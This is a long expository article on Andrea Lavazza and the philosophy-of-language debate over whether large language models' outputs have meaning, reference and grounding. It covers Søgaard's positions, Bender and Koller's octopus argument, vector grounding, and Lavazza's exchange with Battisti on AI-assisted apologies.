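# Andrea Lavazza on Large Language Models, Meaning and the Philosophy of Language

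## What it means to ask whether a language model's words have meaning

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage will continue. Developers usually then tune it on people's judgements of its answers. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on such models and write fluently about almost anything. Philosophers of language disagree about whether the resulting sentences mean anything or whether readers supply all the meaning.

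Andrea Lavazza is an Italian philosopher and Associate Professor of Moral Philosophy at Pegaso University. The university's page *Andrea Lavazza* lists his research in neuroethics, including work on free will, human enhancement and brain organoids, and his more recent interest in the ethics of AI. His co-author Mirko Farina is a full professor of philosophy at Huaqiao University in Xiamen, China, and directs a laboratory for embodied AI and human-machine interaction, according to his signature in *Reminder, CFP* (2025). They wrote *ChatGPT in society* (2023), a review of the social issues that LLMs raise. Whether an LLM's words have meaning is a separate question, and it helps to start with how the LLM produces them.

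### How a model produces a sentence

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a mechanism called attention then updates every token's vector at each layer of the network with a weighted mixture of the vectors around it, and the weights reflect how relevant each neighbour is. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that "bank" starts with the same vector whether the text concerns rivers or money. Attention then uses the surrounding words to give the two uses different vectors. From the final vectors the network computes P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}), the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. After "The capital of France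 is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. The program adds a token to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights over a corpus that often holds trillions of words, until the predictions are good. The pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions, so developers tune it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked.

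Many current models also take images, and most people use a model inside a larger product. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists tools, document retrieval, external memory and actions with feedback among the components that shape what such a product does. The older sceptical arguments often concern a system exposed only to text. They may hold for a bare pretrained model but need extra premises for a chatbot that can look up a map of Paris.

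Millière and Buckner argue that a language model's being a next-token predictor doesn't show that it cannot mean anything by its words. They call the inference from mechanism to incapacity the redescription fallacy. The training objective explains how the network got its weights, but it doesn't fully describe what the network does with them, and later tuning changes the objective anyway. They are equally wary of the opposite mistake of treating a fluent answer as proof of competence. Such an answer is only defeasible evidence, because a model may pass a test by relying on some shallow regularity or on test items that were in its training data.

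### Five questions about one sentence

Suppose a chatbot prints "The capital of France is Paris". One can ask at least five things about it.

1. Does the sentence have linguistic meaning, the meaning that its words conventionally have in English?
2. Does "Paris" refer to the city?
3. Does the model mean something by the sentence?
4. Does the model understand the sentence?
5. Is the model conscious?

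Popular discussion often conflates the questions of whether language models have general intelligence, consciousness, understanding, beliefs or intentions, and whether they use words meaningfully, as Grindrod (2023) complained in an essay for World Philosophy Day. Grindrod assumes the answer is no to all but the last, which he treats as open. *Technohybridism* (2026) likewise separates meaningful output, reference and understanding in describing the focus of most philosophical work on LLMs and language.

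The distinction between linguistic meaning and speaker meaning is central to asking whether a language model's words have meaning. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green explains linguistic meaning as what a community conventionally uses words to say. Speaker meaning is what a speaker aims to get across on an occasion, often by getting the audience to recognise that aim (the analysis goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice). The two can easily differ. If two spies have agreed on "The capital of France is Paris" as a password, the sentence is still about France, but the spy who says it means something like "I am your contact".

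Green uses the distinction to argue that LLMs' words have linguistic meaning, on grounds that require very little of the machine. Green borrows J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act: uttering words as words of a language, in a way sensitive to its grammar. Green might utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only which word is the noun and which is the verb. The words would still mean that the dog barks, and a listener could judge them true or false. If dust happened to settle on a floor in the same shapes, there would be no words, because grammar played no part in producing the shapes. There is good experimental evidence that LLMs are sensitive to grammatical structure, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and produce real words with their usual meanings. Stone and Stojnić (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They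 call meaning "a low bar", which a chatbot can clear without mental states or intentions.

If that is right, it is a mistake to argue that an LLM's sentences lack linguistic meaning on the grounds that it has no communicative intention. Green finds this argument in the 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues that called LLMs "stochastic parrots".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that the two kinds of meaning are this independent. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that literal meaning itself needs a speaker's intentions. "A bat is stuck in the window" may concern an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they say that what the speaker had in mind settles which. The Paris sentence is ambiguous too, since "capital" can also mean wealth and there is a Paris in Texas. On their view, a "no" to the question about what the model means would require a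 "no" to the question about linguistic meaning. Ambiguity alone does not establish this, because a sentence with two possible readings still differs from a sentence with none. They recognize this and add a more general argument that marks and sounds have no significance of their own, and that it takes an intention to bring a particular use under one set of conventions rather than another. Anyone who treats the first three questions as independent is assuming that this argument fails.

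Whether a phrase refers to anything is a separate question from whether it has meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, but there is nothing for it to refer to. Reference also does not require understanding. Grindrod cannot say what the essential feature of molybdenum is, yet uses the word for the same stuff that chemists talk about, plausibly because of the linguistic community Grindrod belongs to. Semantic externalism is the more general view that what words refer to depends partly on history, community and environment. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) applies this point to LLMs. It accepts that training only on linguistic form does not give a system a speaker's intentions or perceptual situation, but argues that this leaves the question of reference open.

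"Paris" could refer to the city in a model's sentence even if the model means nothing by the sentence. When a station loudspeaker plays a recording about the noon train to Paris, the name refers to the city, but if anyone means something by the announcement, it is the railway. Speaker meaning can also occur without understanding, and understanding without speaker meaning. A tourist can use a memorised foreign phrase as a greeting without knowing what the words mean, while someone reading silently understands a sentence but means nothing by it.

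"Understand" is also the least settled word on the list. For Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, it involves commitment to a content, sensitivity to error and responsiveness to reasons, and current LLMs do not qualify. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defines three kinds by a model's internal organisation instead:

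- conceptual understanding, in which the model links the different manifestations of one thing (say, "Paris" and "the French capital") in a single internal feature;
- state-of-the-world understanding, in which it learns factual connections between features and keeps track of changes;
- principled understanding, in which it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them.

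Which city is a country's capital is a brute fact, so the Paris sentence calls for conceptual and state-of-the-world understanding but leaves little for a principle to explain. A model could have both kinds of understanding and still fail Krzanowski's test. Researchers have also been divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The systems have changed a great deal since then.

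Krzanowski also uses an example to separate consciousness from understanding. A person who cannot read Egyptian hieroglyphs copies them carefully and deliberately. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose but understands nothing of what the signs mean, so consciousness is not enough for understanding. The example does not show that understanding is possible without consciousness, though the three kinds just listed make no mention of experience. The term "consciousness" is also ambiguous. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, or raw subjective experience, from access consciousness, meaning information available for reasoning and verbal report. Its results could arguably count as evidence of some form of access consciousness in language models, but they do not directly address phenomenal consciousness. Millière and Buckner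 see an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current LLMs are unlikely to be conscious. In a survey they cite, however, 67% of US adults attributed some degree of phenomenal consciousness to ChatGPT.

### Søgaard's five positions

A map of the available answers comes from Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*. It rests on a distinction between two parts of semantics. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text: if someone buys a car, it follows that they buy a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns the relation between words and the things in the world that they stand for. A theorist can grant or deny LLMs inferential semantics, reference that comes from inside the model, reference that comes from outside it, and reference that only chatbots tuned on human feedback enjoy. That makes sixteen combinations on paper. Søgaard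 finds five with defenders:

1. Syntax only. LLMs register which forms follow which, and have no semantics. Søgaard attributes this to John Searle, and to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller.
2. Inference only. LLMs learn how expressions bear on one another, but their words do not refer. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold this view.
3. Reference through internal structure. The relations among a model's vectors resemble the relations among things closely enough to connect the words with the world. Søgaard's own earlier papers belong here.
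4. Reference through communicative chains. The model's words refer because its use of them descends from human use, much as a name passes from one speaker to the next. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue for this, and so do Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever.
5. Reference for chatbots only. Feedback from people supplies what pretraining lacks. Patrick Butlin holds a version, as do Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière.

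Søgaard thinks the syntax-only and inference-only views differ little. LLMs generalise to text they have not seen, and most can memorise only a small fraction of their training data, so they have to guess, and guessing well requires a grasp of how expressions relate. One proposed test is whether the model has a world model, by which Søgaard means a broad network of concepts with recognisable relations between them. The paper acknowledges that this test is hard to apply, because a model that distinguishes verbs from nouns can look very much like one that distinguishes processes from things.

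The case that language models learn more than inferential relations between words rests on alignment. Researchers have matched the word vectors of two languages and extracted a bilingual dictionary without training the software on any translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax or inferential relations. But the match is between one representation and another, so Søgaard claims only weak reference, which relates words to some representation of the world, and not strong reference, which relates them to the world itself. Matching "Paris" with its French counterpart, or with photographs of the city, is weak reference at most.

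Søgaard offers a thought experiment against the chatbots-only view. Suppose a pretrained model is already so good at dialogue that tuning changes none of its parameters. The models before and after tuning are identical, yet on this view only the tuned one understands language, and the same difference holds between copies of the two that people put online. Søgaard calls this absurd. An externalist need not find it very troubling, since externalism already allows two internally identical speakers to refer to different things when their histories differ. Søgaard's own conclusion, a sixth position on which internal structure and external chains both ground reference, seems to allow the same result.

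The objection to communicative chains is that they are too easy to establish. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal link to human text as a good model, and nobody would say that it understands. This example counts against a theory of understanding, but someone who holds that words can refer even when the speaker barely understands them can accept it and keep the theory of reference. Søgaard's paper uses "semantic understanding" for several things that the Paris example shows to be distinct, and the difference affects the argument here. The map also leaves out speaker meaning and consciousness. Even the syntax-only view, read as a claim about what goes on inside the model, is compatible with Green's claim that the printed sentence is ordinary English.

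### The debate in 2026

Millière and Buckner trace much of the disagreement to metasemantics, the theory of what makes an expression or a mental state have the meaning it has. Sceptics start from grounding and ask what could connect a text-trained system's symbols to things without an outside interpreter. Externalists look to the history of the words, and disagree about whether borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. A third group holds that a concept's meaning comes from its role in a network of other concepts, and text records a great many of the links in that network.

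The inference-only view fits naturally within this last approach, known as conceptual role semantics, but Millière and Buckner list several difficulties with the approach. If meaning depends on the whole network, a change anywhere could change every meaning in it. It is also unclear how relations between symbols could produce truth conditions, or whether statistical correlations amount to inferential roles. They add that Ned Block's original version of the theory required concepts to mediate between sensory input and behaviour, and that LLMs have neither sensory input nor behaviour in any straightforward sense. This last objection looks weaker for a model that takes images and acts through tools than for one confined to text, but the others apply to both.

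In a 2024 paper, Grindrod argues instead that the debate has mostly applied the wrong kind of theory. A metasemantics of mental content would explain what makes a state inside the model be about Paris, while a metasemantics of linguistic content would explain what makes a particular use of the word "Paris" meaningful. The second kind of theory can appeal to a language that existed before the model did. Grindrod doubts that LLMs meet the conditions for mental content but argues that their outputs are meaningful. Which evidence is relevant also depends on the choice of theory. Alignment between vector spaces matters a good deal to someone who looks for reference in a model's internal structure, but hardly at all to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who would want to know whether the model can intend anything.

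## What Lavazza and Farina have written about language models

Farina and Lavazza stated their view in one sentence of *ChatGPT in society*, where they wrote that LLMs "are not sentient or conscious, do not have semantic capacity or intentionality", and so have no moral status. The sentence comes in a passage about freedom of speech, and the paper gives no argument for the claim about semantic capacity. The texts by Lavazza discussed here contain no developed theory of meaning, so his view has to be inferred from remarks he made while arguing for other conclusions.

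The journal received the paper on December 23, 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published it in June 2023. The paper discusses the version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5, though a footnote mentions GPT-4, which also takes images. Most of the text concerns security, propaganda, social bias, jobs, copyright and education, and Lavazza and Farina call their work "only preliminary and certainly partial". The 2023 sentence is an early position on whether LLMs have human-like capacities or only match patterns in a shallow way, a question on which Millière and Buckner still found researchers divided in 2026.

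### Associations, meanings and originality

Farina and Lavazza briefly describe, in conventional terms, how developers train LLMs, and they are impressed by the results. They say that ChatGPT doesn't copy and paste from the web but composes its own text, which could pass for the work of a fairly cultivated person. As a sample, they print a reply it gave to a question from one of them, which describes ChatGPT as a computer program without feelings, experiences or opinions. They are right not to use this reply as evidence for their own denial of consciousness, because a company that trains a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers can shape what it says about itself, whether or not it is true.

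The phrase "stochastic parrots" appears twice in the paper. In the introduction the authors report that many experts apply it to LLMs, and they set against it the models' extraordinary performance. Later they use it themselves. LLMs can reproduce a writer's style as stochastic parrots, they write, "but not as a conscious writing artist". Here they cite a 2019 paper by François Chollet, which is three years older than ChatGPT and so cannot be evidence about ChatGPT in particular. The next sentence contains the paper's nearest approach to an argument from meaning:

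1. LLMs are systems based on "frequentist associations (and not meanings)".
2. A system of that kind cannot produce fully original content.
3. So LLMs appear unable to produce fully original content.

The authors leave the middle step unstated, and the cautious "appear" is theirs.

"Frequentist" presumably refers to how often words occur together. Taken literally, that is a poor description of an LLM. A table of word counts gives no way to continue a string of words that nobody has written before, and most long prompts are such strings. An LLM can continue them because it has learned in training to represent similar contexts with similar vectors. The authors may only mean that the model learns statistical regularities among words, and that such regularities are not meanings. This is a fair description of what a text-only model learns from. But Søgaard and the defenders of inferential semantics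 disagree with the sceptics about whether a rich enough system of regularities could amount to a grasp of meaning, and the authors assume an answer in their parenthetical remark. They also infer what the model cannot do from how it works, which is the kind of inference that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

Following the philosopher Margaret Boden, the paper defines creativity broadly, as a capacity to link ideas in new ways, put things to unfamiliar uses or open up untried options, which may help people solve problems, communicate or entertain. This definition does not require the creator to mean anything. The authors accept that people can use ChatGPT for creative tasks, and they expect an LLM to achieve "some creativity" when a person guides it, mostly by synthesising and recombining earlier works. They deny only that its content is *fully* original, but they do not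 explain what "fully" adds, given that human writers also recombine earlier works. If full originality takes a conscious artist, then the argument depends on consciousness and not on the contrast between associations and meanings. The authors were also judging the chatbots of 2022 and early 2023, so applying their conclusion to current systems would require fresh evidence.

The paper's best example of machine imitation is an experiment by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues. They trained GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett, asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each question from the model without picking the best ones. Then they asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five. Experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, readers of philosophy blogs just under 50%, and ordinary participants barely more than the 20%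 expected from guessing.

Farina and Lavazza use the result to ask whether Dennett-like philosophy could infringe intellectual property. The result also bears on the debate about meaning, though it does not favour either side. If experts pick the wrong answer about half the time, the quality of a text is a bad guide to whether a philosopher or a model produced it. Someone who thinks that LLMs understand could find this encouraging. Someone who agrees with Farina and Lavazza will reply that Dennett meant his answers and GPT-3 did not mean its own, and that readers should not expect to find this difference in the text.

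The pair returned to creativity with Giuseppe Sartori and Witold Pedrycz in *Machine learning in human creativity* (2024). They review deep learning's contributions and shortcomings in several creative fields, then consider how its spread may affect people and their creativity. They recommend a balanced assessment over a pessimistic one because, they argue, these models are here to stay. Assessing the technology's effects in this way does not require deciding whether a program means what it writes. In *The Philosophy of Generative AI* (2025), Farina invited papers on the philosophical questions for a special issue of *Synthese* that he is editing with Fenrong Liu, but the invitation does not commit either editor to a view.

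### What the free-speech passage assumes

Farina and Lavazza deny semantic capacity to LLMs while discussing whether freedom of speech might cover what they write. Some people might say that it does, the paper suggests, but not because LLMs are agents comparable to humans. Set out in steps, the authors' reasoning about agency runs:

1. LLMs are not sentient or conscious.
2. LLMs do not have semantic capacity or intentionality.
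3. So LLMs lack moral status.

It isn't clear how much the claim about semantic capacity contributes. A newborn baby has moral status without any command of language, so semantic capacity in the linguistic sense is not necessary for it. If a thing without sentience cannot have moral status, the first premise is enough. Lavazza had already worked on moral status for years. The catalogue of Pegaso University lists papers by him on consciousness in cerebral organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, and on their place "in the moral landscape". The moral status of organoids can be discussed without asking whether they can mean something by a word. In the 2023 paper, too, the semantic claim looks more like part of a general description of what the machine lacks than a necessary step in the argument.

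Still, the claim settles some of the five questions about "The capital of France is Paris". Lavazza and Farina explicitly deny that the model is conscious. It also follows from what they say, though they do not spell it out, that the model means nothing by the sentence in Grice's sense. Intentionality is the property of being about something, and an intention is always about what one intends to do. A system with no intentionality therefore has no intentions, including the communicative intention that Grice requires. They would presumably also deny that the model understands the sentence, since "semantic capacity" is the closest the paper comes to understanding, but they do not define the term, so it is hard to know which kind of understanding they would deny. They do not discuss whether "Paris" in a model's sentence refers to the city.

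Their wording on linguistic meaning points the other way. In a passage about jobs, they speak of "algorithms capable of creating meaningful text from simple questions or prompts". This is a passing phrase, so it is only weak evidence of their view. But it is consistent with the denial of semantic capacity if the text has the ordinary meaning of its English words and the denial concerns the machine that produced it. Green draws much the same distinction.

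The rest of the free-speech passage makes better sense on this reading. Farina and Lavazza give two reasons for protecting speech. The first is that speech expresses the subjectivity and freedom of an individual who has a right to make their thoughts public. This does not apply to LLMs. (They do mention "their thoughts" at this point, but a system without intentionality would have none, so the phrase is probably loose.) The second reason is that nobody knows everything, and any contribution may add to what everyone knows. They say LLMs can contribute a great deal in this way, and they expect that court cases over an LLM's right to free speech would be hard to decide. But a text can hardly add to people's knowledge unless it is about something and can be true.

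Their worry about disinformation depends on the same assumption, because a sentence has to mean something before it can be false. They say the major problem with the technology is that it has no reliable mechanism for checking the truth of what it reports. One of their examples comes from Gary Marcus, a critic of LLMs. Shawn Oakley had asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines in the style of disinformation, and it made up a study in a leading medical journal that found the COVID-19 vaccine effective "in about 2 out of 100 people". One of the authors also got made-up information after asking about Garry Kasparov's best chess game. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that readers supply the meaning and still end up with false beliefs, which would explain the harm just as well. The paper doesn't consider that possibility.

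Andrea Tortoreto makes a fuller case for a similar denial in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models* (2026), which appears in the same university repository as Lavazza's work and might be mistaken for his. Tortoreto argues that LLMs lack answerability, roughly the standing of someone whom others can hold to account for what they say, and that they operate through a meaning they do not own, a condition the paper calls semantic parasitism. On this account, training on human feedback adjusts a model to norms that exist elsewhere, among people. Tortoreto attributes the lack of answerability to the architecture, so a system built very differently could in principle take part in giving and answering for reasons. Farina and Lavazza do not say whether their own denial would extend to such a system, or whether they mean to deny all intentionality or only the original kind, which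 a thing has independently of its users and makers.

### An apology written with ChatGPT

Lavazza wrote about chatbots again in 2025, without Farina, in an exchange about couples. Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, had argued that the value of some actions in a romantic relationship depends on who performs them and not only on their results. Apologising is the main example. In Battisti's story, Jamie and Kia have quarrelled, and Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, looks over the responses and sends them to her.

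The sentence "I'm sorry I ignored you" has the same linguistic meaning in a novel, in a chatbot's draft and in a message from Jamie, but it can be Jamie's apology only in the message. The exchange is therefore about the speaker meaning of the person who uses the model, and neither philosopher needs to hold that ChatGPT is sorry.

Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, accepts the ethical concerns but argues that generative AI can support authenticity in a relationship if people use it reflectively and with a degree of co-authorship. In his version of the story, Jamie refines the prompt, adjusts the language until the message seems right and edits what the chatbot returns. Battisti reports two arguments that Lavazza builds on this case. The first is that Jamie, aware of being short of words or emotional resources at that moment, may find words through ChatGPT that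 would not have come otherwise. The second draws on Kant's view that an action gets its moral worth from the agent's recognition that it is a duty, not from its harmony with the agent's inclinations. If Jamie turns to ChatGPT out of a good will, to fulfil the duty to apologise, there is something commendable in that.

Battisti (2025) replied the same year in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, which restates the standard. Kia must be able to recognise that Jamie is the author of the apology, having done the thinking and feeling it takes, and that it fits the person she knows from the relationship. When a message has two authors, she cannot tell who contributed what. Battisti would allow Jamie to use ChatGPT to translate, correct typing errors or check whether a phrase might be misunderstood, because ChatGPT is then a proofreader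 and not a co-author.

This objection is stronger as a point about what Kia can know than about what Jamie means. Someone who buys a card with a printed verse and signs it can mean every word, and Jamie has done much more than sign. But Battisti's standard for authenticity includes recognition by the partner, so showing that Jamie meant the message would not be enough to meet it. The two philosophers are closer on what happens afterwards. Lavazza concedes that Kia might not count the obligation as fulfilled unless Jamie shows signs of having learned something about handling disagreements. Battisti accepts that Kia may wait to see whether Jamie learns before judging.

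Battisti answers the Kantian argument by saying that authenticity never required acting on inclination. An arrogant person who hates apologising still has to put up with the unpleasantness of doing it in person. Battisti adds that a duty presupposes the ability to carry it out. If Jamie can manage only a plain apology alone and needs ChatGPT for a better one, Jamie has a duty to give the plain one. The point about ability seems to leave part of Lavazza's argument unanswered. As Battisti reports it, Lavazza claims that using the chatbot can be commendable, and people often deserve credit for doing more than they have to.

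The word "co-author" fits ChatGPT poorly on either Battisti's or Lavazza's account. Battisti defines authorship by a cognitive and emotional process, and Lavazza had written two years earlier that LLMs have neither consciousness nor intentionality. If Lavazza is right, ChatGPT can supply the words of the apology, but only Jamie can mean anything by them. A friend who suggests a phrase might mean it too. Lavazza was not persuaded by Battisti's treatment of this comparison with a friend. Battisti replies that help from friends can raise the same problem, and that AI differs mainly in always being available and seldom refusing. His reply does not consider the friend's capacity to mean something.

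Lavazza also draws on the extended mind theory, which holds that things outside the head, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's thinking. He suggests that cases like Jamie's might stop being a problem if people could one day reach an LLM directly and in real time, perhaps through a brain-computer interface. Battisti thinks this may be persuasive as speculation but has little relevance to people who now use AI in their messages and email. If the theory did apply, the words would be Jamie's because the model would be part of how Jamie thinks, and it would not need any semantic capacity of its own.

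## Grounding and reference: can text alone connect words to the world?

Farina and Lavazza only assumed that LLMs work without meanings. Others have argued for something similar, reasoning that a system trained on text has no contact with the things the text is about. This worry goes back to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 about the AI programs of the time. Those programs manipulated symbols by rules based only on the symbols' shapes. A programmer could say that a symbol stood for a red block, but Harnad asked how it could stand for anything without someone to interpret it.

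Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell Harnad's main example, in which someone who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more strings, never to the things they refer to, such as horses. Harnad's solution was to tie symbols to sensory representations, which he thought neural networks might supply. But a network trained only on text seems to be in much the same position as the learner.

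### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, tried to show that this position is hopeless. They call anything observable about language its form, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. The relation, M ⊆ E × I, is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding e means recovering i from it.

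A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays constant across contexts. A listener first gets from e to s, then uses the situation and some guesses about the speaker to get to i. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the person has to work out that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller claim that training on form alone gives a system too little to learn either relation. Their story for this runs as follows:

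1. A and B speak English and live alone on two islands. They send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable.
2. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies.
3. O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because it is mostly social and only has to be coherent.
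4. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O has never come across rope or a coconut, so O sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said to messages with similar wording. A may well accept this.
5. A bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. O has nothing useful to say, and A would discover the deception if she lived long enough.

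Bender and Koller conclude that O never learned what the messages meant. O's replies seemed meaningful because A assumed a person with intentions was at the other end.

The story's prediction that O will eventually fail has held up poorly for LLMs. In 2019 Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early LLM, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, as Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out, LLMs often gave plausible answers to such questions. LLMs are trained on far more text than two islanders' messages, but Bender and Koller had claimed that no amount of form would be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. Their version keeps the intuition that O's messages mean nothing in themselves, however useful they are.

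Even if that intuition is right about O's understanding, it does not show that the messages lack linguistic meaning. Bender and Koller themselves say that A works out the meaning English associates with O's words, so those words must have a meaning in English. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) note in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that Bender and Koller argue about what a system can learn from form and don't directly consider whether it could produce meaningful language without having learned it.

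### Grounding a vector

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that LLMs face a version of Harnad's problem, with vectors in place of symbols. They think that much of the confusion about it comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use in five ways:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to something in the world, as the name "Paris" or a map of Paris connects to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations, such as the sight of a football pitch or the movement of a kick.
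- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is the work that people do in conversation to make sure they have understood each other.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of facts, such as a medical database.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds connect some representations to further representations, which leaves unexplained how any of them connects to the world. This counts against Harnad's own solution too. Suppose that brain implants recorded everything that millions of people saw, heard and did, and that a network learned to predict the next few seconds of a recording. It would connect "coconut" with the look and weight of coconuts, but it would have only recordings to learn from, just as an LLM has only text. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*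 that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

Drawing on philosophical theories of mental representation, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. One is that an internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. LLMs can meet this condition indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote their training text. Most people who talk about enriched uranium are also connected to it only indirectly. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2021 study in which Liétard and colleagues used language models' representations of cities to predict the cities' GPS coordinates better than chance.

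The other condition is that the state must have the function of carrying the information, because evolution or learning favoured it for doing so. A match in structure is not enough, since it is easy to find some mapping between almost any two structured sets. Carrying information is not enough either, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it. By contrast, natural selection favoured some neurons in the visual cortex for responding to edges, so if one fires when there is no edge, it has misrepresented the scene.

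Pretraining does not obviously give an LLM such a function, because a network that predicts the next token does well whenever it matches the text, even if the text is false. Tuning on human feedback adds a different standard, because people rank the model's answers partly by whether they are true. Training then favours internal states that help produce true answers. If the model names Lyon as the capital of France, it fails by a standard that depends on France and not just on the text.

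The weak point is that raters reward what they believe to be true. If they all shared a mistake, tuning would favour the mistaken answer, arguably selecting for information about the raters' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a state can keep its function while often being wrong, as when prey animals react to predators that are not there. But whether the animal's reaction is useful depends on whether there is a real predator, while the model's reward depends on the rater's opinion. In a later blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robot models that learn from combinations of images, language and actions. They say that training these models favours at least some internal states because they help the system to act successfully. The worry about raters' opinions has less force in this case.

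Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model can have referential grounding without eyes or a body, and they grant it to some text-only chatbots. They deny it to CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, because it has no obvious source of a standard of truth. Nor do they think an LLM gains grounding by breaking a robot's instructions into steps, if the robot's successes and failures never change the LLM. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello seems to have developed an internal representation of the board.

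None of this amounts to understanding. Neurons can represent edges without understanding what an edge is, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same may be true of an LLM's internal states. If their argument is sound, some of those states, and the outputs they help to cause, are about the world whether or not anyone interprets them. In the later post they add that the contents may not match human concepts at all. A state could then help to produce the word "Paris" but be about something other than Paris.

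### Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen begin with words and largely set aside the model's internal states. In an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, ants at a picnic happen to leave a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have not said anything, though someone could read their tracks as a sentence, whereas Luke has said something false, since Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

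Luke had never heard of Giuseppe Peano until he read a one-sentence article that made this mistake. His only substantial belief about Peano is false, though it is true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's message would be about Gödel and true. It is false because "Peano" in his message refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen follow Putnam and Saul Kripke in explaining this by the history of the name. Somebody gave Peano the name, other people picked it up, and a chain of use leads from them to the article and on to Luke, but not to the ants.

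The same goes for other words. People can refer to things they could not identify, as in Grindrod's molybdenum example, partly because they rely on experts to identify them. In Putnam's best-known example, a distant planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and behaves exactly like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on Earth and on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each population had been talking about.

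With this in place, Mandelkern and Linzen can say what is wrong with a tempting argument against LLMs:

1. An LLM receives only strings of symbols.
2. The form of a string does not determine what it refers to.
3. So an LLM's words cannot refer.

The strings an LLM receives have histories, and a word's history can determine what it refers to even if the person using the word knows nothing about that history. If a model learned "Peano" from the article that Luke read, its lack of experience with Peano would be no more of an obstacle to reference than Luke's. This rebuts the argument but doesn't prove that an LLM's words refer, as Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge. They leave open whether an LLM belongs to a community of speakers in the way that borrowing a name requires.

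One reason for doubt is that borrowing reference may require an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reject any requirement that speakers intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, since Luke's case rules it out. They find it more plausible that a speaker needs an implicit intention to use the word as the community does, which even a small child can have. They do not settle whether LLMs can have such an intention.

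They do deny that intentions are needed to choose between two senses of a word. In "Kim won't eat the kiwi", the surrounding text may show whether the kiwi is a fruit or a bird, and researchers have found that a model's vectors for the different senses of a word form separate clusters. This partly answers Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of the bat in the window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still object that the clusters show which reading fits best but don't explain what makes it the right one.

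### Why history may not be enough

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag argues that a word's history does not in general fix its reference. The paper criticizes what Ostertag calls naïve externalism, the view that history alone fixes reference. Ostertag finds this view in Mandelkern and Linzen's reasoning, though they don't explicitly endorse it.

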